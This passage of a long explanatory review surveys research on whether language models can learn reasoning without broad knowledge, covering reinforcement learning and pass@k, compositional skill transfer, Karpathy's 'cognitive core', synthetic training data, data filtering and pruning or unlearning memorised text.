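where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A beginner rated 2,000 points below a champion would score about one point in 100,000 games and would learn almost nothing from the results. Against an equal opponent, the average score is one half. Self-play keeps the opponent equal at every stage, so even random players produce wins to learn from, and the opposition improves at the same rate as the learner.

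AlphaZero also received feedback on individual moves. Its network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search program uses these to look ahead and arrives at better probabilities, π. After the game ends with result z, training reduces

(z − v)² − the sum of π log p over all moves,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The network thus learns from the search at every move as well as from the result of the game.

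AlphaZero is good evidence that a network can master a demanding skill without broad knowledge, but not that it can do so without easier versions of the task. It learned by playing against itself, so early in training its opponent was as weak as it was. Most reasoning problems don't adjust to the learner's level in this way. A hard theorem, for example, is just as hard at the start of training as at the end.

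Some of what such a program learns during training may be unnecessary for its final skill. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the training of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. After three hours, the program focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner, but it later dropped this focus. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early, only much later in training. The early focus on capturing could have helped the program learn better strategies, or it could just have been the first strategy the network found, and only training without that phase would show which.

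### Does reinforcement learning add skills to a language model?

A language model usually starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, when it already has many skills. If its scores then rise, it may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by allowing many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of solving a problem is

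1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises its chance to 60% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, its pass@1 rises to 30% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models (the versions from before reinforcement learning) overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The researchers also read a base model's working for 25 problems it seldom got right and found at least one valid solution to 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models'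 results.

They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more common without adding new ones. Distillation, which trained a student model on a stronger model's worked solutions, improved results at every number of attempts.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied that training does little to encourage new skills if the base model can already solve the problems. They designed a task the model could not have seen before, using 25 functions that transform strings of letters and have uninformative names such as "func_16". One function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another reverses a string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh".

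In the first stage, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned each function separately by training on its own correct solutions. In the second, it saw only the functions' names and received a reward for a correct final string. The researchers then tested it on combinations of functions that they had left out of the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
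|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

On hard problems that combined five functions, a model trained by reward on single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Without reward training on pairs, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the combination. After reward training on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

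Training on strings also helped with Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned only the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number problems. Rewarding it on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although it was never rewarded for solving a Countdown problem. A model trained on string combinations without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

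This comes close to supporting the junk claim, because playing Countdown doesn't require reversing strings. The skill that transferred was probably a general ability to carry out several steps, which the model still uses. Practice on Countdown itself might have taught this skill at least as well.

The ability may not have been new. The first stage contained about 116,000 solutions to single-function problems, which may have taught the model to stop after one function. Llama had also seen a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common. Rewards on pairs of functions could have partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed.

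Other experiments also show that practice on component skills alone is often not enough for solving problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reward on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, yet usually failed when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training included no combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that transfer in the other direction is weak. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs of problems scored 69.39% on chains of three, compared with 40.27% for a model trained on the original single problems.

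Programming is an exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write simulations of moving objects from six separate kinds of problem. It then solved 60–70% of some unseen combinations, up from almost none. The paper suggests that skills are easier to combine in code, where this can mean merging two parts of a program. The model still solved almost none of the problems with motions that required a qualitatively different solution.

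### What the earlier training has to contain

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) obtained a result in *Select and Improve* that conflicts with the string experiment. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model first learned from worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. These solutions went through the operations forwards, backwards or in a random mixture of the two. The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

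| Methods in the worked solutions | Before rewards | After rewards on short problems | After rewards on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. Models that had seen only one improved at it if they had room to, but never developed the other. This suggests that broad training has a different benefit, in that it provides several methods that reinforcement learning can select from.

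Krishnamurthy and colleagues then linked several problems so that each answer fed into the next. Models that had seen worked solutions to two-part problems improved on problems with three to five parts, while those that had learned only the separate skills did not improve at all. The researchers conclude that, in their setting, reinforcement learning extends an existing ability to combine steps but doesn't create one.

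The two studies' results may differ because of the size of the jump between stages. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining two functions, the smallest possible combination. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts, and a model that almost never succeeds receives almost no rewards. Rewarding their model on two-part problems first would show whether it needed worked examples or an easier starting point.

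Nobody knows exactly which combinations appeared in an ordinary language model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by generating all their pretraining data. Their transformer learned rules for replacing groups of letters. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". After pretraining on random chains of these replacements, the model had to reduce long strings to a single letter and received a reward only for the correct final letter.

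A limit on answer length made the hardest problems impossible to solve one rule at a time, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It first got better at applying single rules and only later began combining them into shortcuts, which it reused on other problems.

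Imitating its own successful attempts worked less well. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference through the method of reinforcement learning they used, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It makes a feature of those attempts more or less likely in proportion to

(share of successful attempts with the feature) − (share of failed attempts with it).

Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successful attempts and nine of twelve failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so training discourages it. A model trained only to imitate successes would learn the shortcut from half of its examples.

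The most informative test varied how the moves that shorten a string were arranged in the pretraining data. The model developed shortcuts readily when these moves had often followed one another, and did much worse when they were just as common overall but more scattered. Exposure to the separate rules was therefore not enough, and the model also benefited from examples of the rules used in sequence.

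Pretraining also included moves that lengthen a string, which the final task never uses. Shortcuts appeared sooner when these moves were rarer. This is slight evidence against the junk claim, but the researchers never removed the moves entirely, and making them rarer also produced longer runs of useful moves.

The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits per level at four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. It also correctly applied one type of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

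These results contradict the view that reinforcement learning can only make complete solutions more frequent. But they are consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the base model can already do, because the new solutions consisted of steps from earlier training.

### Easy-to-hard schedules

When a training method compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as one reason standard training struggles to go beyond the base model, because the problems that most need a new approach produce no successful attempts to reinforce. The table shows how often a group of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures.

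| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

Raising the difficulty as the model improves would keep most problems in the useful range, much as self-play does with opponents. In the arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, rewards on short problems did not improve either single method, but rewards on longer ones greatly improved the backward method.

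Yet a schedule may add little if the mixture already contains problems of many difficulties. For its deduction experiments, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model by reward on word problems that needed one to five steps of inference, then tested it on problems that needed 11 or more. Its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 3% before training to 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. Before this training, the model already solved 95% of one-step problems and 39% of five-step problems, so it could earn rewards at every level from the start. By contrast, when Lenski and colleagues removed all the simpler rewards in their experiment, the programs could earn no reward for intermediate steps.

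Models can also learn skills in an order that no one set for them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the kinds of expression that models learned to build in Countdown. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d), which split the work into two equal parts, before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)). Both use four numbers, so a schedule based only on how many numbers a problem contains would treat them as equally hard.

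## Training reasoning on clean or knowledge-poor data

Much of the web text that language models are trained on before reinforcement learning seems useless for reasoning. A developer could remove only the noise, which gives clean data, or also remove most facts, which gives knowledge-poor data. Most of the evidence is about clean data.

### The cognitive core

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the internal algorithms that let the model solve problems. He wants to keep the algorithms and remove most of the knowledge. He suspects that knowledge holds models back, because they rely on memory when a situation is unlike anything on the internet. He said that people memorise badly, which forces them to look for general patterns.

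Karpathy guessed that a cognitive core might need only about a billion parameters, when the best models of the time had around a trillion. He thought that in 20 years a model of that size could hold a productive conversation, recognize when it lacked a fact and look it up. Patel asked why the core shouldn't be smaller still, given how quickly models had shrunk. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't reason internally if it has to look everything up.

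Some evidence suggests that junk in training data reduces how much useful knowledge a model can store. *It's All Training* (2026), a report from the AI company Pleias, cites experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. When the training data contained seven parts junk to one part useful text, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. The experiments measured stored facts, so they don't show that junk also reduces a model's ability to reason.

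Karpathy had explained in 2024 why nobody could build such a core directly. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He concluded that models must "first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models to rewrite the data in a cleaner form. Each model would help produce the training data for the next.

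The billion-parameter core would come at the end of this series. In the interview, Karpathy also expected intelligent models to refine the training data and the core to be distilled from a much better model. He can therefore hold that the core doesn't need to train on the whole web, even if the first large model did.

### Whether thinking needs knowledge

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He argues that knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence, and that someone with the same abstract ability but far less knowledge would in practice be "kind of dumb". He also doubts that the noise is useless. He infers that stock-ticker symbols must be useful because companies could easily filter them out, though he admits that he doesn't know enough to be sure. The inference depends on companies having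 already removed whatever doesn't help, which Karpathy disputes.

Sean Goedecke writes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that people learn a way of reasoning from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. He worries that if the technique depends on those examples, a model that loses them will lose the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions that don't fit into a small model. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a small model had an internal pattern for dogs, while a larger one also had patterns for animals and pets.

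As counterevidence, Goedecke also notes that GPT-3, which probably had 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on the broad multiple-choice test MMLU, while a model 58 times smaller now scores about 65%. But many MMLU questions test factual knowledge, so this is better evidence that small models can hold a surprising amount of knowledge than that they can reason without it.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models gain from knowing facts. It uses two matching sets of over 6,000 linked documents, one with real names and the other with invented names of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Models could still apply general knowledge in the invented world, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, but not their knowledge of particular people and places.

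Six models answered questions that required combining several facts and moved between pages by following links. The knowledge advantage is a model's score in the real world minus its score in the invented one. The changes in the table are for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Task | Help available | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | About 20 points |
| Questions | One search | 1.3 to 4.0 points larger than with no help |
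| Questions | Repeated searches | 5.2 to 10.3 points smaller than with no help |
| Questions | The right documents, among others | None, or reversed |
| Navigation | Names of links | About 20 to 30 points |
| Navigation | Links and full pages | 7.0 to 9.3 points smaller than with links alone |

Given the right documents, the models reasoned at least as well about the invented world as about the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorised facts can distract a model from the text it is given, which agrees with Karpathy's view.

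Knowledge helped the models decide where to look. Their searches found fewer of the right documents in the invented world than in the real one. For example, one model in the real-world version was trying to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area, and it reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and that its page probably links to pages about Brussels. This is a problem for the cognitive core, which is supposed to make up for its lack of knowledge by looking things up. But all six models had learned from broad text, so the experiment shows what models use once they are trained and doesn't show what they needed in order to learn to reason.

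### Learning to reason before learning language

Han and colleagues want to separate reasoning from knowledge at the start of training. In a version of their 2025 paper titled *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, they begin their argument with tests in two deliberately awkward programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge lays a program out on a grid, where execution can travel in any direction. The prompts explained the rules and gave examples, so the models didn't need to know either language beforehand.

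Six models averaged about 12% on the Brainfuck tasks and 29% on the Befunge tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct Brainfuck programs 95% of the time when the task was to copy five characters, but only 1% of the time when it was to sort five items. No model wrote a working Befunge program to calculate factorials.

Han and colleagues argue that next-token prediction lets models learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. A model trained on thousands of sums can lower its loss by learning where the equals sign goes, without learning to add. They suspect that such shortcuts leave the model in a local minimum that it can't escape through later reinforcement learning.

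Han and colleagues tested this idea with Go on a small board. One network learned from rewards alone, and others started by imitating strong human players. The reward-only network won every game against a pure imitator. It also beat imitators that had gone on to learn from rewards, winning 66% or 92% of games depending on how strongly a penalty kept those networks close to their original play. The researchers accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same standard. The penalty therefore explains much of the difference, although developers often use a similar penalty for language models.

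Their second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise perpendicular vectors.

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| Rewards only | 94% | 93% |
| Bare answers, then rewards | 100% | 80% |

Training on answers without working taught the model to skip the working, and it kept doing so after rewards were introduced. This is a good reason not to train a model on answers alone, but it isn't evidence against pretraining on web text, because the most successful version was also pretrained that way.

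Their proposal to reward reasoning from the start runs into the sparse-reward problem when applied to ordinary language. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10²³ possible five-token answers, compared with 100,000 for a vocabulary of ten symbols. They would therefore start with synthetic tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules, and then increase the vocabulary and the difficulty. To move on to language, they would keep the network's middle layers and replace or adapt the input and output layers. The finished system would read short passages at a time and store its knowledge in a separate memory.

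The plan is a curriculum of narrow tasks. The finished model would not need to play the logic games, and their symbols would disappear with the old input and output layers. If the plan worked, it would show that a developer can deliberately choose a model's narrow skills, but not that the model can do without them.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks might be too narrow to transfer to language. The experiments with procedural data give their proposal some support, although those models were also trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Han and colleagues also cite the benefits of training on computer code, but *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* did not find that standalone code helped with difficult mathematics.

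### Unfamiliar languages and current models

Newer models still do badly on such tests if they have to write the program without help. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 problems in five obscure languages. The top models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, even with several rounds of error messages. Showing them three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

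The results are very different when models can work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on four of the five languages and let them edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem.

| Agent | Average, four languages | Brainfuck problems solved | Brainfuck, written directly |
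|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 79 of 80 | 29 of 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 64 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 12 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 4 of 80 | not tested |

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, although nobody had suggested this. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Generators written in JavaScript and Rust also worked well. The last column shows the results when the researchers banned generators.

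A written description of the strategy did not raise Sonnet's score on Brainfuck, so the description was evidently not enough for Sonnet to carry the strategy out. A library of helper code based on the stronger agents' work raised its score from 12 to 64. Haiku reached only 7 with the same library.

These results undermine the original test as evidence that pretraining on text leaves models stuck with poor reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved only 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, but almost all of them when it could experiment. However, it succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into one in a language it knew well, which fits Mowshowitz's view that knowledge is part of thinking. The lower scores when generators were banned are harder to interpret. They may reflect the difficulty of bookkeeping more than weak reasoning, since people would also struggle to write thousands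 of characters of Brainfuck by hand.

### How much noise to filter out

If noise only wastes a model's capacity, developers should filter it out. With limited computing power, strict filtering does help. The best filter becomes looser as the budget grows, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). If F is the best share of documents to keep and C is the amount of computing, the paper estimates that

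F ∝ C^0.14

for one collection of web text and F ∝ C^0.25 for another. A thousandfold increase in computing would then multiply the best share by 2.6 or 5.6. At 10²³ arithmetic operations, the formulas recommend keeping the top 10% of the first collection and the top 30% of the second.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that as computing budgets grow, unfiltered data eventually gives the best results. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes through the data. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low computing budgets, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

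The filtered versions were at a disadvantage because they contained so little text. The smallest had about 14 million tokens, so long training runs on it repeated the same documents hundreds of times. The result shows that the rejected pages contain something useful, but it doesn't show that the noise itself is useful, because a filter that rejects a whole page also discards any good paragraphs on it.

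A second set of experiments tested noise more directly by adding junk to the sample, including real documents with their words in random order. The shuffled text harmed small models, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of it than without it. Mohri and colleagues point out that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

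The other kind of junk was strings of made-up words, which contain no information about language or the world. These strings had little effect on larger models, and a small amount improved the results. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings either discouraged overfitting or happened to resemble real text in word length and spacing. The benefit from this useless material was slight, and it appeared in models trained repeatedly on a small dataset. The study also mainly measured how well models predicted text, not how well they reasoned.

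For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, or one two-thousandth of that. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A training run of 10³⁰ operations that makes four passes through the archive would therefore use a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Karpathy's advice to clean up the data remains sound until models approach that scale, even if larger models could one day use what developers now throw away.

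### Brain rot

Junk text seems to do more damage when it comes late in training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from the social network X. In the main comparison, the junk was short, popular posts, and the control was long posts that nobody had liked or shared. The researchers then briefly trained every model to follow instructions. The table shows the scores of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school science questions when it wrote out its reasoning.

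| Share of junk in the extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 |
| 20% | 71.2 |
| 50% | 69.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 |

The models' main new fault was skipping steps in their reasoning. Training on short junk posts lowered the Llama model's score by about 15 points relative to the control posts when it wrote out its reasoning, but by less than five points when it answered the same questions without written reasoning. The junk posts may therefore have changed the model's reasoning habits more than its knowledge. More instruction training and clean text repaired only some of the damage.

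This is not good evidence about noise in pretraining, where junk is mixed with other data and the model sees it before learning to reason. The Llama model lost five points even when trained on the control posts, and replacing a fifth of those posts with junk lowered its score by less than one more point. Xing and colleagues also caution that they tested only one platform and a few models.

### Models that read only synthetic text

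A developer can avoid web noise entirely by having language models write the training data. The best-known early example was Microsoft's phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023. It learned mostly from synthetic textbooks and, according to *It's All Training*, matched the scores of much larger models. Later phi models again included selected web pages.

Synthetic text can easily become too uniform. Karpathy told Patel that if he asks a model ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are the same. A model trained on too many such samples gets worse. *It's All Training* describes a similar weakness in phi-1.5 and its imitators, which relied on one template for rewriting material as textbooks.

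Pleias tried to avoid this in its dataset, SYNTH, which starts from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One helper model writes questions about each passage, and random constraints vary the type of question, its difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. A second helper writes the reasoning and the answer with access to the passage. In a fifth of cases, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. Pleias also added exercises in arithmetic, editing and creative writing, bringing the dataset to almost 80 billion tokens.

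Pleias trained models with between 56 million and 13 billion parameters on this data alone. The main one, with about 600 million parameters, was trained on 158 billion tokens, while Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, was trained on about 36 trillion. The Pleias model scored only 4.7 percentage points lower than Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones.

To isolate the effect of the data, Pleias trained two identical networks, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational web documents. After brief training in answering questions, both were still 16 to 17 points behind the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points behind on open-ended ones. But SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, including multiple-choice exercises, so its model had far more practice at the kind of task in the tests. Its advantage may be due as much to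 the format of the training data as to its cleanliness.

The written reasoning in SYNTH explains little of the gap. When Pleias removed it and kept the questions and answers, multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 41.8%. Open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mainly because of lower scores for truthfulness and for reasoning about nuclear science.

Like the core that Karpathy imagines, the largest SYNTH model usually declined to answer questions about subjects outside its source articles. It declined 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside them. A web-trained model with a similar number of parameters per token declined only 7% of the time. However, 81% of the web-trained model's checkable claims about these subjects were right, compared with 62% of the SYNTH model's.

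SYNTH is clean, but it isn't knowledge-poor, because one of its main purposes is to make models memorise an encyclopedia. Pleias also chose a difficulty suited to small models and left out code generation and long tasks. The results therefore show that a small model can learn modest skills without noisy web data, but not how well such training could teach advanced mathematics or programming.

Some developers combine the two kinds of data. *Nautile-370M* (2026) trained a model on about 350 billion tokens of filtered educational web text for general knowledge, then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH to teach it to reason with that knowledge.

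### The breadth of the teachers

Pleias built SYNTH's question writer on Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model, and trained both helpers on examples from a leading language model. A Qwen model helped with the arithmetic. All these models had learned from far broader data than the students had. The students may therefore have benefited indirectly from that breadth, through the questions and explanations the teachers generated.

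The teacher models may have written good exercises only because they had been trained on a large and messy collection of text. In that case, training on synthetic data moves the need for breadth to an earlier model. It may also be that a web-trained model was just the most convenient choice, and that one trained on a narrower range of text would have worked as well. The SYNTH models' scores would look the same in either case.

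The Pleias models came close to Qwen3-0.6B without training on the noisy parts of the web, so a network of that size doesn't have to train on such material itself to reach that standard. Noisy text may still have been needed to produce the clean training data, just as the inventors of calculus may have had to make mistakes that a student with a textbook can skip.

To test whether the teachers needed broad training, a developer would have to replace them with sources that never learned from the web, such as programs that generate problems and solve them step by step. SYNTH does this partly for arithmetic. A program changes the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculates the answers, but a web-trained model still helped produce the exercises.

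## Keeping a skill while removing what led to it

Even if a model has to learn from broad and messy data, it may not have to keep everything it learned. Researchers can remove other abilities from a trained model to test whether the skill they want to keep still depends on them. But removing one ability without damaging others is hard, because networks rarely store skills in separate places.

### Pruning a network that has two skills

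Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow networks by pruning, which means deleting units from the hidden layers. To choose which units to delete, they removed each one in turn and measured how much this changed the loss on the skill they wanted to keep:

score = | average loss without the unit − average loss with it |.

A unit whose removal raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 0.05. They then deleted units in order, starting with the lowest scores.

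The networks in this test had learned two composite parity tasks with no bits in common, along with the three components of each. The researchers pruned the networks to keep the first composite and lose the second. Accuracy on the first composite fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the composite from scratch, so some of what the networks had learned about it must have survived the pruning.

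Even after the researchers had deleted as many units as they could while keeping the first composite, they could often recover some accuracy on the second. In other networks, which differed only in size or random seed, the same procedure removed the second composite completely.

The two skills were entangled because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping unrelated skills apart. Some units had high scores for tasks in both groups, so deleting them would have damaged the first composite too. A network may also need to represent more features than it has units, and then it has to spread each feature over many units.

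Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the first composite with a group-sparsity penalty, which adds this amount to the loss:

λ × the sum, over all units, of √(the sum of θ² over the unit's parameters).

The square root favours concentrating a skill in a few units. Two units with roots of 3 and 4 contribute 7, while two with roots of 5 and 0 contribute only 5, although the squared parameters sum to 25 in both cases.

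After 10,000 steps with the penalty, the researchers could delete more units without losing the first composite, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. The entanglement therefore came from ordinary training, and the first composite did not require it.

The extra training included no component examples. A network may therefore need such examples to learn a composite but not to keep it, although it may still compute the component parities internally. Testing the pruned network on each component separately would check this more directly.

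### Pruning compared with starting again

Pruning could also produce a narrow model with little compute. Michaud and colleagues compared it with training a small network from scratch and with distillation from a large teacher.

The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. Pruned networks needed less data than alternatives with the same number of units. Only aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units.

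The second task was to predict Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. The pruned models reached a given loss with much less data than models of similar size trained from scratch, including those that learned from an eight-billion-parameter teacher. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

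The choice of which parts to delete made little difference. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the units and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model returned to its original loss of about 1.3. A model that lost the same number of randomly chosen parts reached 1.301. If Python skills had occupied their own region of the network, random deletion should have done more lasting damage.

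These comparisons don't count the resources used to train the general model. They show that a developer who already has a general model should probably prune it to get a narrow one, but not that a narrow model has to start as a general one. Michaud and colleagues tested these pruned networks only on even digits and Python, so the networks may have kept other skills.

### Separating memorised text from reasoning

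In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a language model without harming its reasoning. Their method uses curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as the parameters move in a given direction.

A memorised passage has high curvature in some direction, because a small change to the parameters that store it can ruin it, but that direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose one passage out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 in a direction where the other 999 have none. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.1, compared with 1 in a direction where every passage has a curvature of 1. Across a whole dataset, the directions that store memorised text therefore look flat, while those that many passages share look curved.

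The researchers estimated average curvature from two sets of statistics for each parameter matrix, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its output. Each set has its own main directions. Pairing a gradient direction of strength λ_i with an input direction of strength μ_j gives one component of the matrix, with a curvature of about λ_i μ_j. The edit keeps components in order, starting with the largest product, until they account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. If the gradient strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total of 20, so the edit deletes the other three components.

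Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 feed-forward layers in OLMo 2 7B. The table compares the result with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses examples of the text it should remove to learn which parameters to delete.

| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recital of memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Exact recital of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
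| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia, with a source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on the main logic tests. But its score on a test that involved counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, so its reasoning with numbers held up much less well than its logical reasoning.

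In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the original model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit removes whatever the model seldom needs, so its effect is consistent with either explanation. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

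BalancedSubnet did far less damage to arithmetic while removing nearly as much of the memorized training text. Arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on being able to recite those passages. But BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations in place, and the edited model often produced nonsense where the original would have recited a passage.

These results give some support to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, since the model could still reason about material in its prompt after losing the ability to recite most of the text it had memorised. However, the edited model kept most of its factual knowledge, and it predicted ordinary text somewhat worse than before. Merullo and colleagues warn that the memorised text may return after further training.

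### Separate circuits for recall and reasoning

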